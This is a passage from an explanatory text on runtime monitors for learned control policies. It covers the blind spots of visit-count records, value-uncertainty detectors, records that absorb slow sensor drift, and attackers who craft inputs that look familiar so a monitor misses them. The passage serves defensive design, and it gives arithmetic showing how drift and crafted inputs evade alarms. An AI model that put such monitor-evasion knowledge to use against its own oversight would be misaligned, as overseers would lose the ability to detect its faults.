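Early in training, a walking robot may slip on a patch of ice hundreds of times. It then learns to go around the ice and gets little practice there afterward. If a monitor's record covers all of training, the icy cells have hundreds of visits and count as familiar. When someone pushes the trained robot onto the ice, it may fall without the monitor raising an alarm. Smaller cells don't help, because the robot visited these exact states during training.

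Recording the frozen policy instead removes this error, as it does with exploration counts, but it doesn't help with states that the policy often visits and handles badly. Haider and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee anything about how the policy performs on familiar ones.

The builder can record outcomes as well as visits, and accept a region only if the episodes that passed through it usually ended well. This takes more data than counting visits. If 20 independent episodes passed through a region without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate there would still be about 14 per cent.

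A monitor can also measure how uncertain the policy's value estimates are. UBOOD, a detector by Sedlmeier and others, switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the estimates vary. Prashant and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell rarely visited, uncertain states from common, predictable ones in an unaltered environment. UBOOD's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88, about the same as their own detector's on three of the four tasks. When gravity, mass or similar properties changed, its AUROC fell to between 0.38 and 0.67. Value uncertainty can therefore supplement a transition-based monitor but not replace it. The test in the unaltered environment is also weak evidence about the ice, because its uncertain states were rare ones, not states with many early visits.

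In some states, more training would not help. Prashant and colleagues point out that an action may have almost no influence on what happens next, as when a vehicle is already sliding. A monitor can classify such a state as familiar and correctly predict the range of outcomes, even though the policy has almost no control over them.

### Records that absorb a slow shift

A monitor that updates its record can adapt to harmless changes such as the seasons, but it can also adapt to a fault. Consider one that raises an alarm when a sensor reading is more than three standard deviations from a running mean. After each reading, the mean moves a fraction η of the way towards it. If the sensor drifts by v per step, the average gap between reading and mean changes according to

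new gap = (1 − η) · old gap + v

and settles at v/η. With η = 0.001 and a drift of 0.0002 standard deviations per step, the gap never exceeds 0.2 standard deviations. After 100,000 steps the sensor is wrong by 20 standard deviations, but the alarm rate has risen only from 0.27 to 0.32 per cent of steps. With a fixed mean, an average reading would have passed the limit after 15,000 steps.

Monitors that store individual points have the same weakness. If a monitor accepts any state within 0.1 of a stored point and then stores that state too, a policy whose state changes by 0.05 at each step can drift any distance from the original points without raising an alarm. A rule against storing states that raise an alarm doesn't prevent this, because no state along the way raises one.

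The best solution is to keep the original record and regularly compare the updated record with it. In the sensor example, the two means would be almost 20 standard deviations apart after 100,000 steps. A person can then decide whether the change is harmless before the new record replaces the old one. Seasonal changes will also need this review, so the builder loses some of the convenience of automatic updates.

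Slow shifts are hard to detect even for monitors with fixed records. Mittag and colleagues tested only detectors of this kind. One of them, PEDM, had an AUROC in Acrobot of 0.948 when changes of state were enlarged all at once, but 0.894 when the enlargement grew slowly. Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on sensors that drifted during an episode. It scored 1.00 in Acrobot but only 0.57 in Cartpole, where the drift lowered the average reward from 500 to 468.

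### Inputs crafted to resemble familiar data

An attacker who knows how the monitor works can look for an input that makes the policy act badly but still falls in a familiar region. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a small change to an image of a 1 made a classifier read it as a 4. Finer regions give the attacker fewer inputs to choose from, but every familiar region still contains inputs that are not in the reference data. Tests with random noise or natural faults don't measure this risk, because an attacker chooses the input that the monitor is most likely to miss.

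The defence is to make the attacker satisfy several independent checks at once. The monitor can use a sensor that the policy doesn't, measure features that the attacker cannot observe, and check that successive inputs are consistent with the policy's actions. Each check makes it harder to find an input that evades the monitor, but none makes it impossible, so the builder also has to restrict who can alter the inputs or query the monitor.

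Samaddar and colleagues' monitor detected an attacker that changed its strategy but did not try to avoid detection. An attacker that knew the record could try to cause only transitions that appear in it. That would restrict the attacker to situations the defending agent had met in training, though the agent might not handle all of them well.
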